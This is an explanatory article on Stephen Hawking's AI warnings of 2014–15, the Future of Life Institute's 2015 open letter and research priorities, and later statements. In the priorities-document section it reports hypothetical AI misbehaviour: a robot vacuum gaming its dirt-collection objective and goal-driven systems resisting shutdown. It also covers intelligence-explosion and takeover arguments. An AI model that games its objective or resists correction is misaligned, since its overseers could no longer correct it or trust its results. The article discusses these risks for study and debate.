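# Stephen Hawking's signature on the 2015 open letter on AI research priorities

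## Hawking's warnings about AI in 2014

Stephen Hawking (1942–2018) was a British theoretical physicist and cosmologist at the University of Cambridge, known for discovering that black holes evaporate and for his bestselling books about the universe. In January 2015 he signed an open letter that asked for more research on making artificial intelligence (AI) "robust and beneficial". The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the letter. By then Hawking had been warning about AI in newspapers and on television for most of a year. He did no AI research, but he brought an enormous audience to the debate and sat on the advisory boards of two new organisations that worked on the risks of AI.

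One was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre on threats that could wipe out humanity or bring down civilisation. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started it in 2012, and CSER's *About us* lists Hawking on the international panel that joined them. The other was the Future of Life Institute (FLI) itself. Tallinn co-founded it with the physicist Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and three others, and they launched it at MIT in May 2014, according to FLI's *Our history*. Hawking was a founding member of its scientific advisory board, and FLI's *Stephen Hawking in Memoriam* notes that he sometimes answered emails faster than graduate students did. Elon Musk, Rees and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were also on the board by January 2015, as io9 reported in *Prominent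 Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*.

### The article with Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek

In April 2014 Hawking published an article in the Huffington Post with three other scientists: Tegmark; Frank Wilczek, an MIT physicist and Nobel laureate; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. The Independent published a slightly reworded version, *Stephen Hawking*, in Britain on 1 May. *Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp film about a superhuman machine intelligence, prompted the article. The four scientists feared that people would dismiss the subject as science fiction, which they thought could be the worst mistake in history.

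They began with the benefits. Everything civilisation has to offer comes from human intelligence, they wrote, so nobody can predict what people might achieve once AI magnifies it. They expected most people to hope first for an end to war, poverty and disease. They said creating AI would be "the biggest event in human history", but that it might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

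The risks came in order of distance. Armed forces were already considering weapons that choose and kill targets by themselves, and the authors noted that the United Nations and Human Rights Watch had called for a treaty to ban them. Somewhat later AI might transform the economy, with great wealth for some and great dislocation, lost jobs included. For the long run the authors turned to physics. No physical law, they argued, prevents particles from being arranged so that they compute better than the particles in a human brain do. That is a sound argument for a modest conclusion. It rules out a ceiling at the human level, but it gives no date, and it leaves open how hard the arrangement would be to find. (No physical law forbids a city on Mars either.)

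Hawking and his co-authors took their explanation of how AI progress could become "explosive" from the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. In a 1965 paper, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge named it the singularity, arguing that nobody could reliably predict what came after it.

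The documentary film-maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, traced the idea back to 1960, when IBM asked Good to assess the Perceptron, an early machine that learned to recognise simple patterns through a network of artificial neurons. Good decided that such networks were as likely as ordinary programming to produce an intelligent machine, and two years later he was giving the talks on which the paper was based. Barrat noted that people who quote Good tend to leave out the paper's opening claim, that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. They also tend to leave out a condition in the famous line that such a machine is the last invention people need ever make, which is that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

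In their 2014 article, Hawking and his co-authors wrote that one can imagine AI outsmarting financial markets, manipulating human leaders, or developing weapons that people cannot understand. They said its short-term effects depend on who controls it, and its long-term effects on "whether it can be controlled at all". This is probably the most careful sentence in the article, but the article gives no reason to expect that control would fail. Russell gave one the following spring in an interview for Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). The argument he found most convincing was that people might build a system that is extremely good at pursuing a goal that turns out to be slightly wrong. In an example of Bostrom's, a system with no malice is told to make paperclips and turns the planet into a junkyard of them.

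The article ended by complaining that humanity was treating AI more or less as if aliens had sent word that they would arrive in a few decades and it had replied that it would leave the lights on. The authors said that little serious research was under way outside a few non-profit institutes, naming CSER, FLI, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Two of these barely existed, as FLI had not yet held its launch and CSER's first postdoctoral researchers did not start work until September 2015. If anything, this makes the complaint more believable, but the authors were also asking for more of the work their own organisations were set up to do. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on CSER's advisory board, as the University of Cambridge (2014) noted that week, and Wilczek joined a panel at FLI's launch, which CSER described in *A new existential risk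 reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). The author notes in The Independent mention none of these ties.

It is hard to tell how much of the article was Hawking's own. The British headline named only him, but Tegmark had already published much of the long-range argument in *Life As We Know It*, an essay for Edge. That essay makes the same point about particles, uses Good and Vinge in the same way, and gives nearly the same list of outsmarted markets and out-manipulated leaders. Russell had included a section called "What if we do succeed?" in the first edition of the textbook in 1994. Hawking agreed with the article enough to sign it, but the interviews are better evidence of how he made the case himself.

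### The BBC interview

The comedian John Oliver interviewed Hawking in June on an HBO programme, which Salon (2014) covered the next morning. Oliver read out the line about the biggest event in human history, attributing it to Hawking, and asked whether robots were going to destroy humanity. Hawking answered that AI could be a real danger "in the not-too-distant future", because it could design improvements to itself and outsmart everyone.

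The warning that received worldwide coverage came on 2 December 2014, in an interview with Rory Cellan-Jones, the BBC's technology correspondent. Hawking had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a form of motor neurone disease, and spoke through a computer. Intel had just built him a new system with help from the British company SwiftKey, whose software learned how he wrote and suggested his next word. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that when asked about this basic form of AI, he replied, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race."

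Hawking said that primitive forms of AI had proved useful, but that a machine able to match or surpass people would redesign itself on its own at an ever increasing rate. Humans, he argued, could not compete because their biology evolves slowly, and they "would be superseded".

Hawking gave a fuller version of his warning at the same time in the Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*. He said genetic engineering could improve the human race, but people would wait about 18 years to see any benefit. By Moore's law, computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. At that rate, their speed would double twelve times in those 18 years, making them about 4,000 times as fast.

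Hawking had made the same comparison, between 18 years and 18 months, to the German magazine *Focus* in 2001. The British press took it as a call to re-engineer humanity. Carrell (2001), in *Hawking*, reported that he wanted genetic modification to keep people ahead of computers. Amara Angelica (2001), in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, then published the original English wording, in which the urgent remedy was to connect brains directly to computers so that the machines would add to human intelligence. These earlier remarks cast doubt on a claim in Scientific American that Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates had all spoken up in response to Tegmark's initiative. Tegmark may well have prompted the article, but Hawking had made the argument thirteen years before FLI was founded.

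Anyone who wants to get from "full artificial intelligence" to "the end of the human race" has to supply several steps that Hawking did not argue for in the published remarks:

- People will manage to build full AI in the first place. The four-author article at least had the point about physical law here.
- Redesign speeds up and keeps speeding up. Each improvement might instead be harder to find than the last, in which case the process would fizzle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who takes the intelligence explosion very seriously, wrote a long report on how fast such growth would be and classed the question as an open problem. Moore's law does not settle it, because it describes speed and memory, and a faster computer is not automatically a cleverer one.
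- Human beings have only biological evolution to compete with. They also have tools, institutions and other computers, and in 2001 Hawking himself had proposed wiring the computers in.
- Whatever supersedes people also ends them. The Associated Press, in *Hawking* (2014), reported the warning as one of extinction, and "the end of the human race" does suggest that. But chess programs superseded human players and left them unharmed. To get from losing a competition to dying out, one needs some account of what the machines would be trying to do, which is where Russell's argument about goals belongs.
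- Nobody can stop the machine in time. Oliver had asked about simply unplugging it. Hawking answered with an old joke about a computer that, asked whether there is a God, says "There is now", whereupon a bolt of lightning strikes the plug so that no one can turn it off.

These gaps don't show that Hawking was wrong, but they left the BBC's audience with his conclusion and very little of the argument needed to support it. A few sentences in a wide-ranging broadcast interview leave little room for an argument, and people who had thought about the question for longer addressed most of its steps.

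### Replies to the interview

The BBC printed a reply from Rollo Carpenter, the creator of Cleverbot, a program that learned to chat from its past conversations. Carpenter believed that people would "remain in charge of the technology for a decently long time" and that it would help to solve many of the world's problems. He thought the computing power and algorithms for full AI were a long way off, but still expected it within a few decades. He said nobody can know whether a machine that exceeds human intelligence would help people without limit, ignore and sideline them, or conceivably destroy them, though he thought the good outcome more likely. He and Hawking largely agreed that AI "could spell the end" of the human race, but they disagreed about how soon people would lose control and about whether humans "would be superseded", which Carpenter treated as one possibility among several.

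In the BBC's *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?*, SwiftKey co-founder Ben Medlock welcomed the warning but questioned the timing. He said that AI researchers since Turing had been too optimistic and that people should take talk of imminent full AI "with a big pinch of salt". This objection doesn't apply to Hawking's famous sentence, which contains no date, but it does apply to the "not-too-distant future" that Hawking had mentioned to Oliver and repeated to the Financial Times.

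David Dowe, a computer scientist at Monash University in Australia, replied in The Conversation and mostly agreed. He noted that Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, had given a similar warning in 1967. Solomonoff expected machine intelligence to arrive suddenly, perhaps only a month or so after a time when nobody had any serious experience with it. He wanted people to think hard about the dangers beforehand.

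Dowe disagreed with Hawking about where to look for trouble. People were already handing responsibility to machines, in air traffic control, guided missiles and driverless trucks, and Dowe noted that some blamed computer trading for much of the stock market crash of 1987. Such systems could get out of control without consciously taking over, and they might be too fast to repair or even switch off. In one accident Dowe imagined, software mishears speech, a bad automatic translation makes the error worse, and the garbled result corrupts a machine's instructions. On this view, it is a mistake to wait for Hawking's threshold, the moment when a machine matches or surpasses people. This is a fair correction to the interview but applies less to the April article, which had put autonomous weapons near the top of its list.

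### How the article and the interview differ

The two warnings differ in tone partly because of their verbs. Hawking and his co-authors nearly always wrote "could" and "might". They called AI potentially the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and said the bad outcome depended on whether people learned to avoid it. In December Hawking used "could" only once, in the sentence that was widely quoted. He explained it with "would", saying that once full AI existed it would take off and people would lose, whatever they did. He was also more limited in his praise. In the article, he and his co-authors hoped AI might even end poverty, while in the BBC's report he praised the primitive systems that already existed, such as the one he was using to speak.

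Hawking's two warnings from 2014 overlap less than one might expect. Both mention self-improving machines, but the race between computers and slow biological evolution appears only in the interviews, and it is the idea most likely to be Hawking's own. The BBC's report doesn't attribute to him any comments about weapons, jobs, who controls AI or the shortage of research.

Hawking's proposed remedies also differed. In 2001 he wanted links between brains and computers. In December 2014 the Financial Times paired his warning about AI with a call for space colonies, although the threats he listed with that call were nuclear war, global warming and engineered viruses. In his article with Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, the remedy was research, which the open letter also called for a month after the BBC interview.

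## The open letter of January 2015 and Hawking's part in it

The open letter came out of a private conference that Hawking almost certainly did not attend. From 2 to 5 January 2015, FLI brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers together in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to work out what research would help people get the benefits of AI without the harm. It invited no journalists, and nobody could repeat a participant's remarks without permission. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee that included Russell, Tegmark and the three founders of DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought the year before. Sessions covered AI and the economy, the law for autonomous systems, and how and when people might build human-level AI. Bostrom and Musk spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?"

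Some 70 or 80 people came. The letter circulated among them, according to a participant's note published by the Future of Humanity Institute (2015). Conn (2015) wrote in FLI's review of the year, *2015*, that essentially everyone had signed by the end.

FLI announced the letter on 11 January in Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated the same day, reported that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed. Members of the public could also sign. A week later, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted more than 4,000 names in *Artificial intelligence research call* (2015). The letter's current page, FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), shows 11,251.

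That page also gives the publication date as 28 October 2015, more than nine months too late. FLI's press release of 1 July about research grants, Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015), has the same October date at the top. FLI had launched a new version of its website by that October, and the most likely explanation is that it moved its older pages to the new site on 28 October.

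### Hawking's signature

Hawking's name does not appear in the conference programme, the caption to the group photograph, or the participants' biographies in FLI's *The Future of AI* (2015). The biographies are incomplete. A reader of the online post *Slides online from "The Future of AI"* noticed that they omit the writer Sam Harris, who is sitting at the front of the photograph. Still, Hawking was so famous that somebody would probably have mentioned it if he had attended.

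There is also no sign that Hawking wrote the letter. FLI drafted it and named Tegmark as the contact for questions. When the journal AI Magazine printed it that winter, the editors suggested a citation, Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and colleagues (2015), that credited the first ten signatories as authors, and Hawking was not one of them. The acknowledgements in the priorities document, the longer paper attached to the letter, list 22 people but not Hawking.

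Hawking was listed 46th among the prominent signatories, just after Bostrom. The editor's note in AI Magazine's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes the names as the earliest ones, in order. But they fall into rough groups, with AI researchers first, then entrepreneurs, then philosophers and astronomers, so his position probably reflects his profession more than when he signed. CSER named him among the signatories on the first day. His three co-authors on the 2014 article also signed, and Russell's name is first on the list.

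Hawking was an adviser to the organisation that published the letter and an early signatory, but press coverage made his role look larger. ITPro's headline, *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"*, named only him. Live Science's *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn* introduced the signatories as Hawking, Musk and "dozens of other top scientists and technology leaders". Latin Post's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking Warn of Artificial Intelligence Dangers* (2015) reported that the two men had "issued" the letter, and some later summaries list them first among its authors.

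### What the letter asked for

The four-paragraph letter begins with the state of the field. Researchers had spent some twenty years on systems that perceive and act in an environment, and had recently had remarkable success with speech recognition, image classification and self-driving vehicles. Once such abilities leave the laboratory, even small improvements are worth large sums, which attracts investment in further improvements. The signatories concluded that AI's effect on society would probably grow.

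AI research had until then concentrated on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose", meaning that they work equally well for good and bad ends. The signatories' one recommendation was more research on making increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial, which they summed up as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not propose a law, a limit on research or a pause. The words "risk", "danger", "safety" and "superintelligence" do not appear in the text.

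Anyone who had read The Independent the previous May would have recognised one sentence. In both texts the authors call the potential benefits huge, because everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, and add that nobody can predict what people might achieve once AI magnifies it. The endings differ. In 2014 Hawking and his co-authors put an end to war, disease and poverty high on anyone's list. In the letter, "the eradication of disease and poverty are not unfathomable", and war has gone. (It returns in the priorities document as a problem, where the authors ask whether autonomous weapons might start wars by accident.)

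The two texts differ more in what comes next. The 2014 article went on to say that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. The letter says, more mildly, that research should help people to reap the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". Tegmark and Russell worked on both the article and the priorities document, which contains the same sentence about benefits, so the wording most likely came through them. Hawking had already agreed to most of that sentence in 2014, but the version he signed in January left out the warning.

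### The priorities document

The details were in a twelve-page attachment by Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), divided the work into short-term and long-term research.

Much of the short-term half falls outside computer science. Russell and colleagues wanted economists to forecast which jobs machines would take and in what order, and to study remedies such as retraining and a basic income. They pointed out that some groups have lived without needing to work, from ancient aristocrats to many citizens of Qatar today, and asked what makes such groups flourish. They also raised a legal problem: if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, the manufacturers might face 20,000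 lawsuits rather than thanks for the 20,000 lives saved. Other questions were how AI that can interpret camera footage and emails would affect privacy, and whether anyone could define autonomous weapons precisely enough to ban them.

For computer scientists they listed four problems:

- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements ("Did I build the system right?"). Programmers had already done this for seL4, the core of an operating system, but it is harder for a robot, whose designers know only part of the world it will work in.
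- Validity means making sure that a system which meets its requirements does nothing unwanted ("Did I build the right system?").
- Security means keeping intruders from manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping people able to correct a system once it is running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?").

Validity is the least obvious of these, and the document illustrates it with an example from Russell's textbook. Suppose a floor has 100 grams of dirt on it and the designers tell a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible. Cleaning the floor once collects 100 grams. But if the robot can empty its container, it can dump the dirt and clean it up again for a total of 200 grams, then 300, and so on until the battery runs out. The robot is doing what it was told, and a mathematical proof that it collects the maximum amount of dirt would be correct. The designers'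 mistake was to write a requirement about the amount of dirt collected instead of the cleanliness of the floor.

More formally, a verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A verified system can still fail because φ is false in the real world, as when designers assume that a robot's sensors will detect every staircase and a customer has a glass one. It can also fail because ψ is not what people wanted, as with the dirt. No proof can rule out the second kind of failure, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check ψ against.

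The long-term half deals with systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues wrote that few researchers would confidently call the chance of such systems negligible, though they did not claim that such systems were likely. They recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction. They argued that a non-negligible chance is enough to justify a modest investment in research, just as people sensibly insure their homes without expecting a fire.

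This is a reasonable argument for spending something on the research, but it doesn't establish how much. The insurance comparison is a little generous, since an insurer normally pays after a fire, while research on controlling AI might fail. A smoke alarm of unknown quality would be a closer comparison. Rutherford is also a hand-picked example. AI researchers have a long record of the opposite error, predicting success too early. One early signatory wrote in The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence should benefit society, not create threats* that researchers had been predicting success in 30 or 40 years for the last 30 or 40 years.

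The four problems return in harder forms. A system that rewrites itself should ideally prove first that the new version is safe. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system of the necessary strength cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot straightforwardly prove that an equally strong successor is reliable. For validity, Russell and colleagues doubted that anyone could write human values down in full. Even a literal translation of all law into code would not be enough, because lawmakers rely on people to apply the law sensibly. They suggested instead that a system might work out what people want by watching what they do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. For security, they proposed "containers" to confine systems that might misbehave.

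Russell and colleagues explained why a dangerous machine might be hard to switch off, which Hawking had not done in his interviews. When John Oliver asked him about unplugging one, Hawking answered with a joke. A system that chooses whichever actions best complete its task will tend to avoid being switched off, because that would stop it from finishing, even if it has no malice or fear of death. Russell and colleagues therefore wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist when people tried to shut them down or change their purpose.

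"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the paper that accompanied the letter, was much more cautious about the intelligence explosion, the central step in Hawking's warning to the BBC. It quoted a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, had convened in 2008–09. The panel's members reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", though they wanted researchers to define the idea better and find out how likely it was.

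### Why people who disagreed could sign

Tegmark circulated the letter to find common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people who thought the press had maligned their field. He succeeded in getting signatures from both groups, including those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI. Etzioni later complained in public about news coverage of long-term risks. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review, objected that he had surveyed researchers' opinions and ignored what had made Bostrom's book on superintelligence influential. The early signatory who wrote for The Conversation thought that any AI able to threaten society was still some way off, and worried more about jobs and autonomous weapons. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015),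 CSER's executive director, also thought human-level AI was at least decades away and possibly centuries, but drew a more urgent conclusion: "we need that time".

The signatories could all want the same research. A proof that a self-driving car will brake is useful whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence, and someone who expects a superintelligence will want stronger versions of the same techniques. But the signatories disagreed about how much danger there was, so agreement required leaving that question out of the letter.

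Many journalists emphasized danger more than the letter did. The BBC's headline was "Experts pledge to rein in AI research", which Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called a falsehood. The article also criticized reporters for recycling quotations from Hawking and Musk, neither of whom was an AI researcher, without interviewing anyone who had worked on the letter. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to both texts, told the magazine that the popular press goes for "this really extreme angle of superintelligence". For him and his colleagues, he said, "it's not that big of a worry". Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, was alarmed that the coverage dealt almost entirely with superintelligence.

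The complaint about the headlines was fair, since the signatories had not pledged to rein in anything. But the Popular Science article overcorrected. FLI exists to reduce large-scale risks, it had held a three-hour session in Puerto Rico on the intelligence explosion, and close to half of the priorities document is about very capable future systems. Within days the writer added an update conceding that the article had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence.

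Other signatories had more personal worries. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind the new progress, said in Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015) that some people believed the claims of extreme danger and might target AI researchers. Critics on the other side accused the letter's supporters of being against technology. Russell and colleagues "vigorously contest" the label "anti-AI" in the priorities document, and Russell and Tegmark (2015) repeated much the same defence at the end of the year in *Think tank dismisses leading AI researchers as Luddites*.

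### Musk's money and the first grants

The letter attracted funding almost at once, when Musk pledged $10 million to FLI on 15 January for the kind of research it described. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, reported that Musk agreed with the signatories and quoted him: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." They had not used the word "safety", but his reading was fair.

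FLI received nearly 300 applications and on 1 July announced awards to 37 teams. Accounts of the total vary. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* gives $11 million in its title, while the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* describes the 37 projects as sharing Musk's $10 million. *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), by Open Philanthropy, the other funder, explains that FLI had capped the first round at $6 million of Musk's money from the outset. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. That makes $7,186,000, the "about $7 million" in FLI's press release. The $11 million is evidently Musk's whole pledge plus the extra grant.

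The projects followed the priorities document closely. Three teams worked on systems that learn what people prefer by observing them. Others studied how AI systems could explain their decisions, how to keep the economic effects of AI beneficial, and how to keep weapons under "meaningful human control". A new Oxford and Cambridge centre was to study policy. Open Philanthropy considered this the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety. It also criticised the programme because FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, some strong applicants had withdrawn, and deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, was under-represented. The shortage of deep learning projects looks worse now, because deep learning went on to produce nearly all of the leading AI systems.

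Tegmark told the Malay Mail (2015) that until then all the investment had gone into making systems more intelligent, so any grants for safety research were a change. But the first round was small by the industry's standards, at less than 2 per cent of the $400 million that ITPro reported Google had paid for DeepMind. In 2023 the United States and Britain each set up an AI safety institute, though researchers still worry that safety measures are not keeping up with what AI can do. The signatories never named a sum, so nobody can say that funding fell short of their request, but the imbalance they described remains.

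### The 2025 statement

FLI's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably". This goes much further than the 2015 letter, which called for safety research alongside research on more capable systems. Under the statement, the most ambitious work on capability would have to wait for safety research to succeed.

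The statement has 134,015 signatures on FLI's site, about twelve times as many as the 2015 letter. Russell signed both, as did Bengio, who had complained in 2015 about claims of extreme danger. All three founders of DeepMind were among the first ten names on the 2015 letter, but the online guide *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* reports that no leader of an AI company had signed the statement as of October 2025. The letter had asked AI companies to support more research, which they could do while they kept building, whereas a prohibition would make them stop.

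## How Hawking explained his position later in 2015

Hawking gave reasons to fear advanced AI in the nine months after the January letter, which had given none. He did so in a conference talk, a second open letter and written answers to Reddit users.

### The Zeitgeist talk

In May 2015 Hawking spoke at Zeitgeist, a conference that Google held near London. Tegmark (2015), in *Hawking AI speech*, thought of the talk as "A Brief History of Intelligence", and it did start with the second law of thermodynamics and the origin of life. Tech Monitor led with the forecast in the middle, that computers would probably overtake people in intelligence within the next 100 years. In a transcript posted online, *Making AI Could Be the Biggest and Last Event in Human History* (2021), Hawking reached that forecast in five steps:

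1. An earthworm's brain and a computer do not differ in kind.
2. Evolution implies that an earthworm's brain and a human brain do not differ in kind either.
3. So computers can in principle match human intelligence, or exceed it.
4. Computers double their speed and memory every two years, while genetic engineering would improve people more slowly.
5. So computers will probably overtake people at some point in the next century, and people will then need to ensure that the computers' goals are "aligned with ours".

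Hawking offered the first step as his own opinion, without an argument, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that a brain is a kind of computer. The second step doesn't follow from evolution as neatly as he suggested, because a long series of small changes can end in a difference of kind, as when water cools gradually and turns to ice. He needed neither step, since the 2014 article's point about physical law, which he repeated later in the talk, leads to the third step without them.

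Hawking's figure of a hundred years was a guess, not a calculation from Moore's law. In December he had given the doubling time as 18 months, and now he gave it as two years. Over a century, the shorter time gives about 67 doublings instead of 50, or roughly 100,000 times more computing power, but his forecast didn't depend on which figure was right. To calculate a date from computing speed, he would have needed an estimate of how much computing human-level intelligence takes, and some reason to think that the software would keep up. He gave neither. His guess was ordinary for the time. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* reported in 2016 that many researchers took seriously the possibility of human-level AI "within this century".

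The condition about goals was new, since in his BBC interview Hawking had spoken as if nothing people did would matter. At Zeitgeist he called himself an optimist and described the future as a race between the power of technology and people's wisdom in using it. He said people had learned to live with fire by making mistakes and then inventing the extinguisher, but they might get only one chance with strong AI.

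Much of the rest of the talk came from the 2014 article, including the line about the last event in human history. The January letter, which Hawking had signed four months earlier, was milder and left that line out. He also told the audience that the signatories wanted to redefine the goal of AI from raw intelligence to intelligence directed at benefiting humanity. This goes a little further than the letter, which recommended more research.

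### The letter on autonomous weapons

Hawking asked the Zeitgeist audience whether anyone wanted cheap AI weapons to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The same phrase appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which AI and robotics researchers presented on 28 July at a conference in Buenos Aires. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) reported that the signatories included over 1,000 researchers, and named Hawking, Musk and Russell.

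The signatories expected autonomous weapons to be feasible "within years, not decades". They granted that such weapons could spare the owner's soldiers, but thought this would make it easier to go to war. Their main argument was that if one major power pressed ahead, others would follow, and that because the weapons need no rare or costly raw materials, they would become cheap and reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. They therefore wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

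A ban is a different kind of request from the one in January. A single laboratory can benefit from safety research even if no other laboratory does any, but a ban works only if governments agree to it and obey it, including those that expect to win the arms race. It also requires a definition of the banned weapons, and in January "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" still listed as an open question whether one could be written. Hawking was evidently willing to support a prohibition when the technology was specific and close, but in 2015 he asked for nothing like it on AI research in general. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the letter was meant to "help move the UN talks along". The talks have made little progress, and in September 2026 FLI's website reported that ministers and UN officials were still calling on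 states to begin negotiating a treaty.

### The Reddit answers

Hawking gave his fullest account of the risk in October, in an "Ask Me Anything" question-and-answer session on Reddit. The moderators changed the usual rules to suit him, collecting questions from 27 July for readers to vote on and letting him choose which to answer and reply in his own time (*Science AMA Series*, 2023). KSL's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA* reported that he answered 11 of more than 9,000 questions. Tegmark (2015) reprinted the six exchanges about AI in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. They are better evidence of Hawking's views than the broadcast interviews, because he picked the questions and had over two months to think about them.

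One came from a teacher of AI and robotics who kept having what they called "The Terminator Conversation" with students. The teacher told them that the media exaggerated the danger and that the real problem was the ordinary tendency of complex code to behave unpredictably in unusual cases. Software has no motives, the teacher wrote, and only tries to "ruthlessly" optimise a function that people designed. The teacher added that the press presented Hawking as a believer in "evil AI", a view that was not in the letter he signed.

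Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresent what people say. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. Like Russell that spring, he worried about a very capable system whose goals differ from what people want. He compared humanity to ants living in a valley that will be flooded for a green hydroelectric project. The person in charge may have nothing against ants, but the water will still cover their anthill.

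Hawking's view was closer to the teacher's than the teacher thought, since Hawking was worried about systems that ruthlessly optimise a badly chosen function. He added that the same mistake does more damage in a more capable system. His complaint about the media was a little self-serving, because the BBC had accurately quoted his sentence about the end of the human race. But in his answer he explained why AI might cause harm, which he had not done in the interview.

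The anthill is a good illustration because the engineer's goal is a good one. It is weaker as a prediction because people, unlike the ants, will design the AI and can try to make it care about them. Hawking presumably saw this, since he ended by asking the teacher to get students thinking about how to ensure that AI is used beneficially.

### When human-level AI might come

A recent graduate in AI and cognitive science thought a conscious machine that threatens humanity was a very remote prospect, and asked whether Hawking was warning about current breakthroughs or the distant future. Hawking said he meant the latter, and told readers not to trust anyone who claimed to know for sure that human-level AI would or wouldn't arrive in their lifetime. Making AI beneficial might take decades, so he wanted the research to start at once "rather than the night before the first strong AI is switched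 on".

Hawking was right to ignore the word "conscious", since the anthill argument doesn't require the machine to have experiences. His case for starting early is also sound as far as it goes. If nobody knows how long the research will take or how much time is left, waiting for a firm date risks starting too late. But early researchers may study the wrong kind of machine. This was partly a problem with FLI's first grants, which under-represented deep learning.

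Forecasts made in 2026 are far shorter than the century Hawking mentioned at Zeitgeist. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind talks of two or three years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, which is still only 25 years after Hawking's talk. Hawking's forecast is compatible with all of these because it ruled out so little, and if anything he now looks too cautious. His advice to distrust certainty has held up better, because informed people still disagree by more than a decade.

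### AI that designs AI

Another reader quoted the January letter's request for AI that is "robust and beneficial" and asked whether a creature can ever be more intelligent than its creator. The reader also asked how far people can raise AI's intelligence while ensuring that it doesn't surpass their own.

Hawking thought the answer to the first question was clearly yes, because people are smarter than their ape-like ancestors and Einstein was smarter than his parents. These examples show that descendants can surpass their ancestors, but the reader had asked about creators, and apes did not design humans. A chess program that beats its programmers would have been a better example.

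In his second, more useful answer, Hawking wrote that the important line is where AI becomes better than people at designing AI, so that it can keep improving itself without human help. Humanity might then face an intelligence explosion, an idea Good proposed in 1965, and end up with machines further above people in intelligence than people are above snails. Hawking wrote that this "may" happen, whereas in December he had said that it would. An AI that was hopeless at poetry and plumbing could still cross the line if it did AI research well enough. Hawking didn't say whether anyone should stop at the line, which is what the reader seemed to be asking.

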